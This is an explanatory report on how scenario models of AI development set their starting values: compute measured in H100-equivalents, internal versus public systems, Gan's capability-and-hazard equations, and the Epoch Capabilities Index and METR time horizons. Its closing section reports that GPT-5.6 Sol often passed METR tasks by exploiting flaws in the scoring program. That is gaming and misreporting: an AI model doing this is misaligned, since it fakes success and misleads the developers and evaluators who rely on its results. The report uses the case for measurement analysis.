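# Estimating frontier AI capability and computing power for scenario models

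## What is a scenario model, and what must it know about the present?

A scenario model of AI development is a computer simulation of how AI systems, and the organisations that build them, might change over the coming months and years. It starts with a description of the world on a particular date, including how capable the best systems are, how much computing power each leading developer has and how much research work AI already does. A set of rules then turns each month's description into the next month's. Anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and run the simulation again.

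The method grew out of simpler calculations. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), itself a simulation of this kind, traces this history to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI for 2010 based on the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. He later moved the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system like the brain, and added an allowance for improving methods. Tom Davidson's 2023 model included a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Such a loop calls for a simulation, because each month's result changes the next month's inputs.

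### Forecasts, written scenarios and exercises

A forecast is a single answer, usually a date or a probability. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites that survey and points out that a planner who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether any particular decision would change that chance. With a scenario model, the planner can try to find out, for example by halving the supply of chips in the simulation and seeing what follows.

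A written scenario is a story about the future that people compose using their judgement. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the British government uses to test its policies, combines six uncertainties (such as how fast capability grows and how far nations cooperate) into five contrasting narratives, and attaches no likelihood to any of them. Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025) instead told one story in *AI 2027*, in concrete detail and with numbers. They wrote it period by period to the end, then scrapped the draft and started over. A story can include things that are hard to capture in equations, such as a panicking government, but changing an early assumption means rewriting everything after it.

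In a tabletop exercise, people take the roles of governments and companies and decide what to do as events unfold. Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 such exercises. Exercises are good at showing how people might react and how much depends on what the players believe at the outset. Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined human-level AI and how much time they thought they had. But each session requires a room full of people, while a simulation takes almost no effort to repeat. The interactive version of Davidson's model in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises 10,000 runs, each with different settings.

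### How an error in the starting point travels

A scenario model's state variables are quantities, such as a project's computing power, that describe the simulated world at one moment. The model updates them at each step. Its parameters are numbers that govern those updates, such as the yearly growth rate. Its output is the result the user reads at the end, such as a date or a curve.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a small, real example from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The model's state variables include the efficiency of AI software and the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. It has eight parameters, one of which sets how quickly further software improvements get harder to find. METR drew parameter values at random from ranges it considered plausible and ran the model on each draw. In the median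 run, AI takes over more than 99% of AI research tasks in 2032.

A still smaller model has one state variable and one parameter. Suppose a project's computing power triples every year, which is close to the growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022 that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates for all AI chips together. Suppose also that outsiders cannot tell whether the project has the equivalent of one million or two million H100s today (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a yardstick). Stepping both cases forward gives:

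| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | Today | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower starting value | 1 million | 3 million | 9 million |
| Higher starting value | 2 million | 6 million | 18 million |

The ratio between the rows never changes, so the initial error stays the same in proportion, but the absolute gap grows from one million chips to nine million. A project that starts with two million chips reaches any given size about seven and a half months before one that starts with one million, which is a long time in a simulation that moves month by month.

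An error in the growth rate has no effect on the first day but compounds over time. If the true rate were fourfold instead of threefold, the lower starting value would grow to 16 million after two years instead of 9 million. This error would take nearly two and a half years to become as large as the twofold error in the starting value. For short simulations, the description of the present therefore deserves at least as much care as the trend.

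Most models feed computing power into further equations, which can reduce the effect of an error in the starting estimate. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), total computing power doubles every six months, and the pace of progress rises with the square root of the computing power used for research, so four times the computing power only doubles the pace. Capability is measured from 0 to 1, where 1 means systems that surpass human scientists in every domain, and the simulation reaches 1 in about 18 months. If the starting stock of computing power is doubled and research keeps a constant share, it reaches 1 in a little over 14 months. This shift is smaller than the six months gained in computing power itself, but it is not negligible.

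METR's results suggest that a scenario model doesn't always need a precise estimate of present AI capability. METR estimated that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. In its model, AI that does a share *f* of the tasks speeds research up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), so research would be running between 1.33 and 2 times as fast as it would without AI. This wide range has only a modest effect on the simulated date of near-complete automation. How quickly software improvements get harder and how readily capability turns into automation matter more. A rough estimate of the present is probably enough for a model mainly concerned with the 2030s, but a model of the next two years with several competing projects needs a more precise one, because its starting point includes which project leads and by how much.

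### Counting computing power

Computing power enters these models in two forms that are easy to confuse. One is an amount of work, measured in FLOP. A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to produce it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put it at 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

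The other form is capacity, the rate at which a collection of chips can work, in FLOP per second. Training compute relates to capacity as distance does to speed. An H100 has a theoretical peak of roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at that peak would get through GPT-4's training compute in about 28 hours. Real chips run slower, so a few days would be more realistic. A project's capacity is not enough to work out how large a model it has trained, because the training run could have lasted a month or half a year and used all of the project's chips or a tenth of them.

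Because companies own many types of chip, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips (8-bit is a low-precision number format that developers now use widely). Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications, not measured performance. Two chips with the same H100e rating can differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data with neighbouring chips. Epoch AI has since introduced a separate index for comparing chips for inference that accounts for both.

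Inference means running a model after training, whether to answer a customer's question or to write code for the developer's own staff. Training and inference use the same computing capacity, so a project that devotes most of its chips to customers may have less left for building the next model than a smaller rival. The computing power a developer uses may also differ from the amount it owns. The explorer that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers use for research, training and inference, and distinguishes this from how much they own.

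A given amount of training compute yields a better model today than it did a few years ago because methods have improved. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency, which is the capability developers get per unit of training compute, relative to a base year. If a developer uses four times as much training compute as in the base year, with methods three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. In METR's model, software efficiency improves fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold a year at the start of 2026, which together would multiply effective compute by 13 annually.

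Some economists use "compute" and "effective compute" in a different sense. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), compute means the inference capacity that runs automated researchers, and effective compute is the amount of research input that this capacity supplies. This figure measures labour, so using it in a simulation built on training compute would give meaningless results.

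### Public, restricted and internal systems

"The best AI system in the world" can mean at least three things on the same day. The public frontier is the highest capability among models that any customer can use. A restricted release is available only to selected organisations outside the developer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that built it. The paper distinguishes this from development because an internally deployed system is already doing useful work.

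One model can pass through all three stages, skip the middle one, or remain internal permanently. GPT-4 was available within OpenAI for six months before its release, according to OpenAI documentation cited in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). The boundaries between stages are also blurry, since one definition that Pistillo collects counts a system as internal even when a few outside experts have access.

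For a simulation, the internal systems matter most, because developers use them to speed up their own research. A modeller who sets the starting capability at the public frontier may therefore underestimate how much AI speeds up research at the start. The internal version of a model can also be more useful than the released one. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that comply with any request, read the company's private code and launch training runs. They add that companies can keep modifying such systems without providing the fixed versions that customers demand. "The internal model as of 1 October" may therefore not be a single, well-defined system.

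### Why the present is itself an estimate

Hardly any of these quantities appear in a public register. Developers and chip makers treat many of them as commercial secrets, and Kwon and Casper observe that outsiders learn about internal systems only when companies choose to disclose information. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries about internal use, but the summaries are confidential, exclude the underlying test data, and are not independently checked. Outsiders usually learn about the capabilities of public systems at release or soon after. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) could not establish whether companies assess their internal systems the same way as public ones.

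Chips leave more evidence because somebody has to sell them, but Epoch AI still has to assemble its sales figures from earnings reports, company statements, analysts' estimates and press coverage. Nvidia discloses the most. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips, for which the evidence is largely indirect. In most of its 90% intervals (ranges it believes have a 90% chance of containing the true value), the upper end is about twice the lower end, the same ratio as between the two starting values in the example above. Its figures count delivered chips, some of which have not yet been installed in a data centre.

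Disclosures also come at irregular times and go out of date quickly. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, by Sarma and colleagues' count, four leading developers released major new models, each of which briefly claimed top positions on capability tests. Hardware estimates also go out of date, though less visibly. Epoch AI's dataset on chip users, dated July 2026, gives year-end figures. If a project's computing power grew at the industry's rate of 3.3 times a year, a figure for the end of 2025 would be too low by a factor of about 2.4 nine months later. That error is larger than the uncertainty in a typical chip estimate, which is about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. A modeller has to adjust each published figure to the simulation's start date, using a growth rate that is also an estimate and may not hold for the particular project.

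## Which variables do existing scenario models track, and why those?

Some existing models of AI development simulate the world economy, others a single leading project, and others a contest between several companies and governments. This choice determines many of the other variables a model tracks. For example, a model that treats the world as a whole has no variable for one company's lead over another.

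### The world economy and the single project

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimates how long AI would take to get from automating 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to automating all of them. At each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and the dollars spent on the run. It then converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can perform. Davidson's best guess was that 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods would be enough for 20% of tasks, and 10³⁶ for all of them. In the model, as AI performs more tasks, software research, hardware research and the economy all speed up, and the next training run gets bigger.

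In Davidson's best-guess case, going from 20% to 100% takes about 12 years if only human investment drives progress, and about five years if AI also contributes through this loop. The model has no competing companies and no delay between developing a system and deploying it, so it has no gap between public and private capability.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also covers the world economy. Its two central AI variables are the stock of effective compute and the size of the largest training run. Spending on hardware research improves only chips bought afterwards, while spending on software research makes every chip more productive, including those already running. The model assumes that a single planner makes all investment decisions to maximise people's consumption over time. Epoch AI chose a single planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete, but this means the model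 cannot be used to study the effects of an AI race.

The planner also divides compute between training and inference. This affects capability because a system can make up for less training by working longer on each problem. In Epoch AI's example, a system with 10³⁰ FLOP of training that may use up to 100 times as much inference performs like one with 10³¹ FLOP of training. This exchange has limits, and some tasks still require a larger training run.

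The AI Futures Model, which AI Futures Project released in December 2025, follows one leading project in more detail. The leading project splits its computing power in fixed proportions between training runs, experiments and running AI coders. Its effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do and how good AI is at choosing experiments and learning from them ("research taste"). Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the project completes. Multiplying that number by research taste gives the research effort, which raises software efficiency and so effective compute.

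In its model, the AI Futures Project extrapolates time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" would need. Time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. An Automated Coder is an AI that could replace an AGI project's entire coding staff.

### Models with rivals

Models that track several competitors separately mostly rely on people to decide what happens next. *AI 2027* is a written story supported by quantitative estimates. Its hardware figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which starts with the world's stock of AI chips and estimates which companies own them. It then estimates who uses them, since OpenAI, for example, rented most of its chips from Microsoft. Finally, it divides the leading company's share among six uses, including training, experiments and serving customers.

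The training runs in the story follow from this chain. For a fictional model called Agent-1, in training from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean assumed a world stock of 18 million H100e. The leading company uses 9% of this stock and puts 40% of its share into training, or about 650,000 H100e. At 30% of their 16-bit peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second (half the 8-bit peak), these chips perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in eight months, which matches Dean's figure for the run. He also projected the company's revenue, from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, and its R&D uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up its research. The uplift rises from 4 in early 2027 to 2,000 at the end of that year.

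*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which four teams play two states and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among technologies. A facilitator keeps score of four resources: soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. Teams may hide their research from the others, and the facilitator then resolves it privately. Computing power is not one of the four scored resources, but players kept trying to accumulate it in the 43 games the paper reviews.

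*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the Government Office for Science, scores each of its six uncertainties from 1 to 5 for the year 2030 and describes the route there in prose, without dividing it into steps. The scores are relative, so a 1 for capability still means systems substantially more capable than today's.

In the table below, "merged" means that a model has a single capability level for public and private systems together.

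| | Davidson's model | GATE | *AI 2027* and its compute supplement | AI Futures Model | Intelligence Rising | *AI Scenarios 2030* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public capability | Merged | Merged | In the story | Merged | Yes, by team | Score for 2030 |
| Private capability | Merged | Merged | Yes | Merged | Yes, if a team hides research | No |
| Compute per project | Largest training run only | World total and largest run | Yes | Leading project only | No | No |
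| Compute allocation | Yes | Yes, the planner's choice | Yes, six uses | Yes, fixed shares | Research effort only | No |
| R&D uplift | Yes | Only through investment | Yes | Yes | No | In prose |
| Lead over rivals | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | In prose |
| Revenue | No, world output instead | No, world output instead | Yes | No | Abstract budget | No |

Only *AI 2027* has an entry in every row, and it sets who leads, and by how much, as part of the narrative. The three models that run on equations include neither rivals nor company revenue. A month-by-month simulation of competing projects therefore has to combine the variables in *AI 2027* with rules from the equation-based models.

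### One model's equations in full

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model that is small enough to set out completely. It is the same one that underlies *Agreements Have a Clock*. Capability, F, again runs from 0 to 1, and 0 is the point at which AI automates machine-learning engineering. Time, t, is in months. Computing power grows exponentially:

K(t) = K₀ · e^(g·t)

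Gan sets g to ln 2 ÷ 6, so computing power doubles every six months. The project divides it into a share i for serving customers, a share x for capability research and a share s for safety research:

i + x + s = 1

Capability then grows at a rate equal to research productivity times research compute raised to an exponent:

dF/dt = φ(F) · (x·K)^ε

Research productivity, φ(F), represents how much AI helps AI research. Gan sets it to θ · 10^F, which makes research ten times as productive at the end of the period as at the start for the same compute. The exponent ε is ½.

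With the paper's values (θ = 0.01746, K₀ = 1 and x = 0.5), capability initially rises by 0.01746 × √0.5, or about 0.0123 a month. If the project had four times the computing power, x·K would be 2 instead of 0.5 and the pace would be 0.01746 × √2, or about 0.0247. Quadrupling research compute has doubled the pace. This holds only at a given level of capability, because in the simulation capability rises along with compute and makes research more productive. Solving the equations month by month gives this path:

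| Month | Computing power (start = 1) | Capability | Gain in capability per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.022 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.049 |
| 15 | 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.091 |
| 18 | 8 | 1 | 0.35 |

By month 18, the pace is about 28 times the starting pace. The eightfold increase in computing power accounts for a factor of only 2.8, the square root of eight. The remaining factor of ten comes from φ, which Gan assumed.

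The rest of the model concerns danger. Safety knowledge, S, accumulates according to

dS/dt = σ · y(s), with y(s) = ½ + ½ · √(s ÷ 0.05)

so half of the learning happens even if the project spends no compute on safety. The monthly hazard of a catastrophe is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

h(F) is the danger of having a system of capability F in use, and k(F) is the danger of moving to a more capable one. Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). With σ at 0.086 a month and 5% of compute going to safety, a year's learning cuts the hazard at any later capability level to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

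Gan models three such companies competing, with each choosing its own research share. They take 18 months when they race and 69 months when a common rule holds them all to the share that serves their joint interest. The 18-month figure is an input that Gan took from a worked example AI Futures Project published in 2026. He then fitted the strength of the competition so that racing companies would choose the 50% research share he had assumed.

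Adding a rival who lags behind takes one more state variable. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower with capability F_B advances by its own research and also closes a fraction δ of its gap to the leader each month, as methods leak out or others copy them:

dF_B/dt = own research + δ · (F − F_B)

For a follower that starts six months behind, δ is about 0.11, and copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. This result comes from fitting the model to an assumed catch-up time, and nobody has measured it.

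Starting this model from the present would also be awkward. Its capability scale begins at a milestone, so a modeller would have to decide where to place today's best systems, probably below 0. *Agreements Have a Clock* extends the growth rule below the milestone to place the follower, which puts a project six months behind the leader at about −0.058.

### What earns a variable its place

A simulation should track a quantity if it drives other variables, if it can be observed or at least bounded, and if changing it changes the outcome. The models above illustrate each of these criteria.

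Whether a variable affects the others depends on the model. Revenue has no effect in Gan's equations, where customers get whatever compute research and safety don't use, so he has no reason to track it. In Dean's forecast, revenue helps justify the next purchase of chips, so it has to be included. Total computing power and the research share affect capability in Gan's equations only through their product, x·K. A modeller can therefore estimate the product alone if the share never changes, but needs separate estimates if a company can shift chips from customers to research during a simulation.

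Dean acknowledged that variables further along the chain were harder to observe. He called his figures for chip production and for who uses the chips "uncertain but informed", and his figures for what the leading company does with them "a best guess not an informed forecast". The Government Office for Science, by contrast, chose factors that were both highly important and highly uncertain, which makes sense for stories meant to stretch a policymaker's thinking. A simulation needs a starting value for each state variable, so a quantity that nobody can even bound cannot serve as one. It can still be a parameter that the user varies over a wide range.

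Sensitivity is the easiest of the three to check, by changing one input at a time and running the model again. Gan's equations give these times from capability 0 to capability 1:

| Change to the model | Months |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.0 |
| Half as much research compute at the start | 22.1 |
| Computing power doubles every 12 months instead of every 6 | 22.5 |
| Capability makes research five times as productive by the end, not ten | 20.8 |
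| Capability has no effect on research productivity | 30.1 |
| Capability starts at 0.1 | 15.2 |

Halving the starting research compute causes about as much delay as halving its growth rate, so the starting amount is worth estimating carefully. Removing AI's contribution to AI research altogether has the largest effect, so the model has to include this R&D uplift even though it is one of the harder quantities to measure.

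### What moves the AI Futures results

AI Futures Project ran a sensitivity analysis on its much larger model and found that the Automated Coder's arrival date depends most on how long the time horizon currently takes to double, whether each doubling comes faster than the one before, and how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the model, the Automated Coder arrives in 2034 rather than 2029 if the doublings keep a steady pace instead of speeding up. If that steady pace is one doubling about every four months, it arrives in 2030.

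The time horizon required for the Automated Coder milestone is the hardest of these variables to estimate. Eli Lifland has defended a figure of around 130 years, which no test could check. After that milestone, the most influential input is how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows.

Almost all of these are parameters. Of the inputs that matter most, an observer could read only the current doubling time off recent data. This fits METR's finding that a forecast for the 2030s needs only a rough estimate of the present.

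The choice of variables can matter as much as their values. With Lifland's median settings, the AI Futures Model puts near-complete automation of coding about five years later than the model that accompanied *AI 2027* did. AI Futures Project attributes roughly two of those years to a smaller effect of AI assistance before that point, partly because the old model did not properly account for software improvements getting harder to find. Slower growth in computing power and staff adds about a year, and revised parameters, mostly for the time-horizon trend, add about another. The old model included only labour as an input to research, and adding experiment compute accounts for the last year, about as much as the slower growth in computing power and staff.

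### Few variables or many

A small model is easier for users to check. AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. One of these guesses is how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour, which has a 90% interval of 2 to 201 times. Users who cannot check dozens of such values have to trust whoever chose them. A more detailed model can also produce a similar forecast. METR's eight-parameter model reaches near-complete automation of AI research in 2032, while the AI Futures Model with Lifland's median settings automates coding at the end of 2031. The milestones differ, and both models rest on a similar picture of how AI research works, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right. It does suggest that most of the AI Futures Model's detail has little influence on its main forecast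 date.

Leaving a variable out of a model amounts to assuming that it stays fixed or moves in step with something else. In Gan's model, for instance, companies devote the same share of compute to research throughout, but Dean expected compute shares to change more than almost anything else. In his forecast, experiments grow from 4% of the leading company's compute in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, while customers' share falls from 33% to 13%. The Government Office for Science had a milder version of this problem. Its earlier scenarios combined how widely people use AI and how that use affects jobs into a single uncertainty. After peer review, it separated the two because AI can spread widely without displacing many workers.

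The same argument applies to public and private capability. A scenario model that tracks them as one variable cannot represent a company that stops releasing its best systems but keeps using them for research, as Dean expected the leading company to do in 2027. Such a model is unsuitable for studying restricted releases, even if it forecasts milestone dates well.

The argument for more detail is strongest for quantities that a company or government can change on its own, such as the research share or the decision to release a model. Where nobody can measure or control the parameters, it is better to use a few broad ones, with ranges that reflect the uncertainty, than many that look precise. For example, a model could include research taste in a single R&D uplift without losing much over a year or two.

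### A short list

Eight quantities pass the tests well enough to serve as starting values for a month-by-month simulation of competing projects. Private capability is the most doubtful of these, since outsiders can usually only put bounds on it, but too much depends on it to leave it out.

| Variable | Unit | What it drives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public frontier | Benchmark index or time horizon | What customers and rivals can do; the reference point for private systems |
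| Private capability of each leading project | Months ahead of its public systems | How much AI helps with the project's own research |
| World stock of AI computing power, by owner | H100e | The ceiling on what all projects together can use |
| Computing power of each frontier project | H100e | Training, experiments and service to customers |
| Allocation of that computing power | Percentage by use | R&D compute |
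| Algorithmic efficiency | Multiple of a base year | Effective compute |
| R&D uplift | Multiple of the pace without AI | Growth of algorithmic efficiency |
| Distance of each follower from the leader | Months | The race, and how much a pause or a leak would change it |

Revenue is not on the list because it is a state variable only if the simulation includes companies deciding how many chips they can afford. It is still useful as evidence, because a company's accounts show the most computing power it could have bought or rented.

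## How capable are the best AI systems that the public can use?

Of these starting values, the public frontier is the easiest to observe, because anyone can pay to use a public model and test it. Turning the results into a single number is harder. Developers and outside testers report scores on dozens of benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), but within a few years of a benchmark's release, and sometimes within months, the best models get nearly everything right and the benchmark no longer separates them. Scenario modellers therefore rely mostly on two measures that stay useful for longer: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's time horizon.

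### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. It resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different exams. If enough students sat both exams, the examiners can work out which was harder, and can then compare two students who never sat the same one. In the index, AI models take the place of students and benchmarks take the place of exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

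score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α · (C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the values of C, D and α together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out release dates and training compute, so they did not assume the steady rise in capability that they found.

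Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which keeps the formula but uses Bayesian statistics to find a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range and a 90% interval. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

One ECI point raises a model's score more on some tests than on others. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). When a model's ECI rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Each ECI point in that range adds about two percentage points on WeirdML and five on ARC-AGI. When a model already scores near 100% on either test, another ECI point adds almost nothing to that score.

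Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. At that rate, one point is about 26 days of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, so one point corresponded to a time horizon about 15% longer.

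### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon is measured in human working time. Kwa and colleagues (2025) defined it and made the first measurements in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. If nobody succeeded, METR estimates the time. AI models then attempt the same tasks.

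The last step is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and b sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of task length as the measure of difficulty.

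If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a four-hour task, 67% on an eight-hour task and 33% on a 32-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. These values are close to those of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted release from Anthropic. METR put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and the technology writer Ramez Naam gives its 80% horizon as four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

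A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI may finish them much sooner. The 50% success rate applies to tasks like METR's, which mostly have a clear goal and a score that a program can calculate, and not to everything that takes a person two working days. In its post on the paper, METR argues that task length is informative because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

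Forecasters like the measure because it has no upper limit and its unit has meaning outside the test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### The latest values

The ECI figures in the following table come from Epoch AI's dataset, except those for the two newest models, which come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The time horizons of the first three models come from METR's January 2026 table, and that of Opus 4.5 comes from METR's October 2026 data file, as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

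| Model | Release | ECI (90% interval) | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 (121–130) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 (140–143) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 (148–153) | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 (153–157) | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161 (159–164) | 11.3 to more than 270 hours |
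| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 164 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | – |

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that two newer models have since taken the top places on the ECI. A modeller who needs a figure for 1 December 2026 could take GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 from early September and add three months of growth at 14 points a year. The result is between 169 and 170, give or take at least three points.

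METR last logged an update to its tracker in May 2026, before the two newest models in the table came out. The tracker's page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that some models may not be measured for a long time, if at all. On 20 November METR published a new assessment in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a different mix of tasks that adds much longer ones and more open-ended ones. According to MIT Technology Review, as cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but models are weaker at judgement than at coding.

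A modeller can also use the ECI to estimate a missing time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the ECI explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points above Claude Opus 4.5. At five points per doubling, that is 3.2 doublings, which would put its 50% horizon at about 45 hours. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index in a similar way and estimated 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models.

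Such a figure is a prediction, not a measurement. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of the starting model, Claude Opus 4.5, runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, and that uncertainty alone gives a range of 25 to 96 hours for Astra. The conversion from ECI to time horizon is also imprecise. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same ECI, but METR's January table lists their horizons as 214 and 320 minutes.

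### Running out of hard tasks

METR calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured on the task set it used until autumn 2026. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that the newest models already failed relatively few of its tasks. When only a few long tasks remain difficult for a model, one or two lucky passes can move its estimated horizon by hours.

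Very high scores cause a similar problem for the ECI. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. Scores like these show that a model's ability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, but they are little help in estimating by how much. Epoch AI therefore rates a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so it has to keep finding harder tests.

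Epoch AI also has to replace scores of exactly 100% because of how it fits the curve, and it chose to use 99.9%. This choice can affect a model's estimated capability. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model with an expected score of 99% is 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while one with an expected score of 99.9% is 33 points above it. Tim H (2026) raised this sensitivity as a weakness of the new version in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

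Very hard new benchmarks have the opposite problem, since almost every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are until some models start to do well on them.

### How long do the tasks really take people?

METR's curve also depends on how long tasks take humans, and it treats those times as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertain times. If METR's times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

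However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that affects all models equally cancels out when they are compared, so METR's data are better evidence for the growth rate than for the present level. A scenario model needs both, and at one doubling every four months, a 2.3-fold difference in the present level equals nearly five months of progress.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold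 increases. Beyond 30 minutes, the relationship is close to the one METR assumed, so this affects the older part of the trend more than recent values.

### What counts as a pass

GPT-5.6 Sol has the widest range in the table because it often cheated. A model can sometimes pass a test like METR's by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR estimated 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. An intermediate treatment gave 71 hours. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress if the figure doubles every four months.

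The lowest of the three figures, 11.3 hours, is the safest choice for a scenario model, because a developer that wants working software gains nothing from a model that fakes a passing score. But it may understate ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it without cheating.

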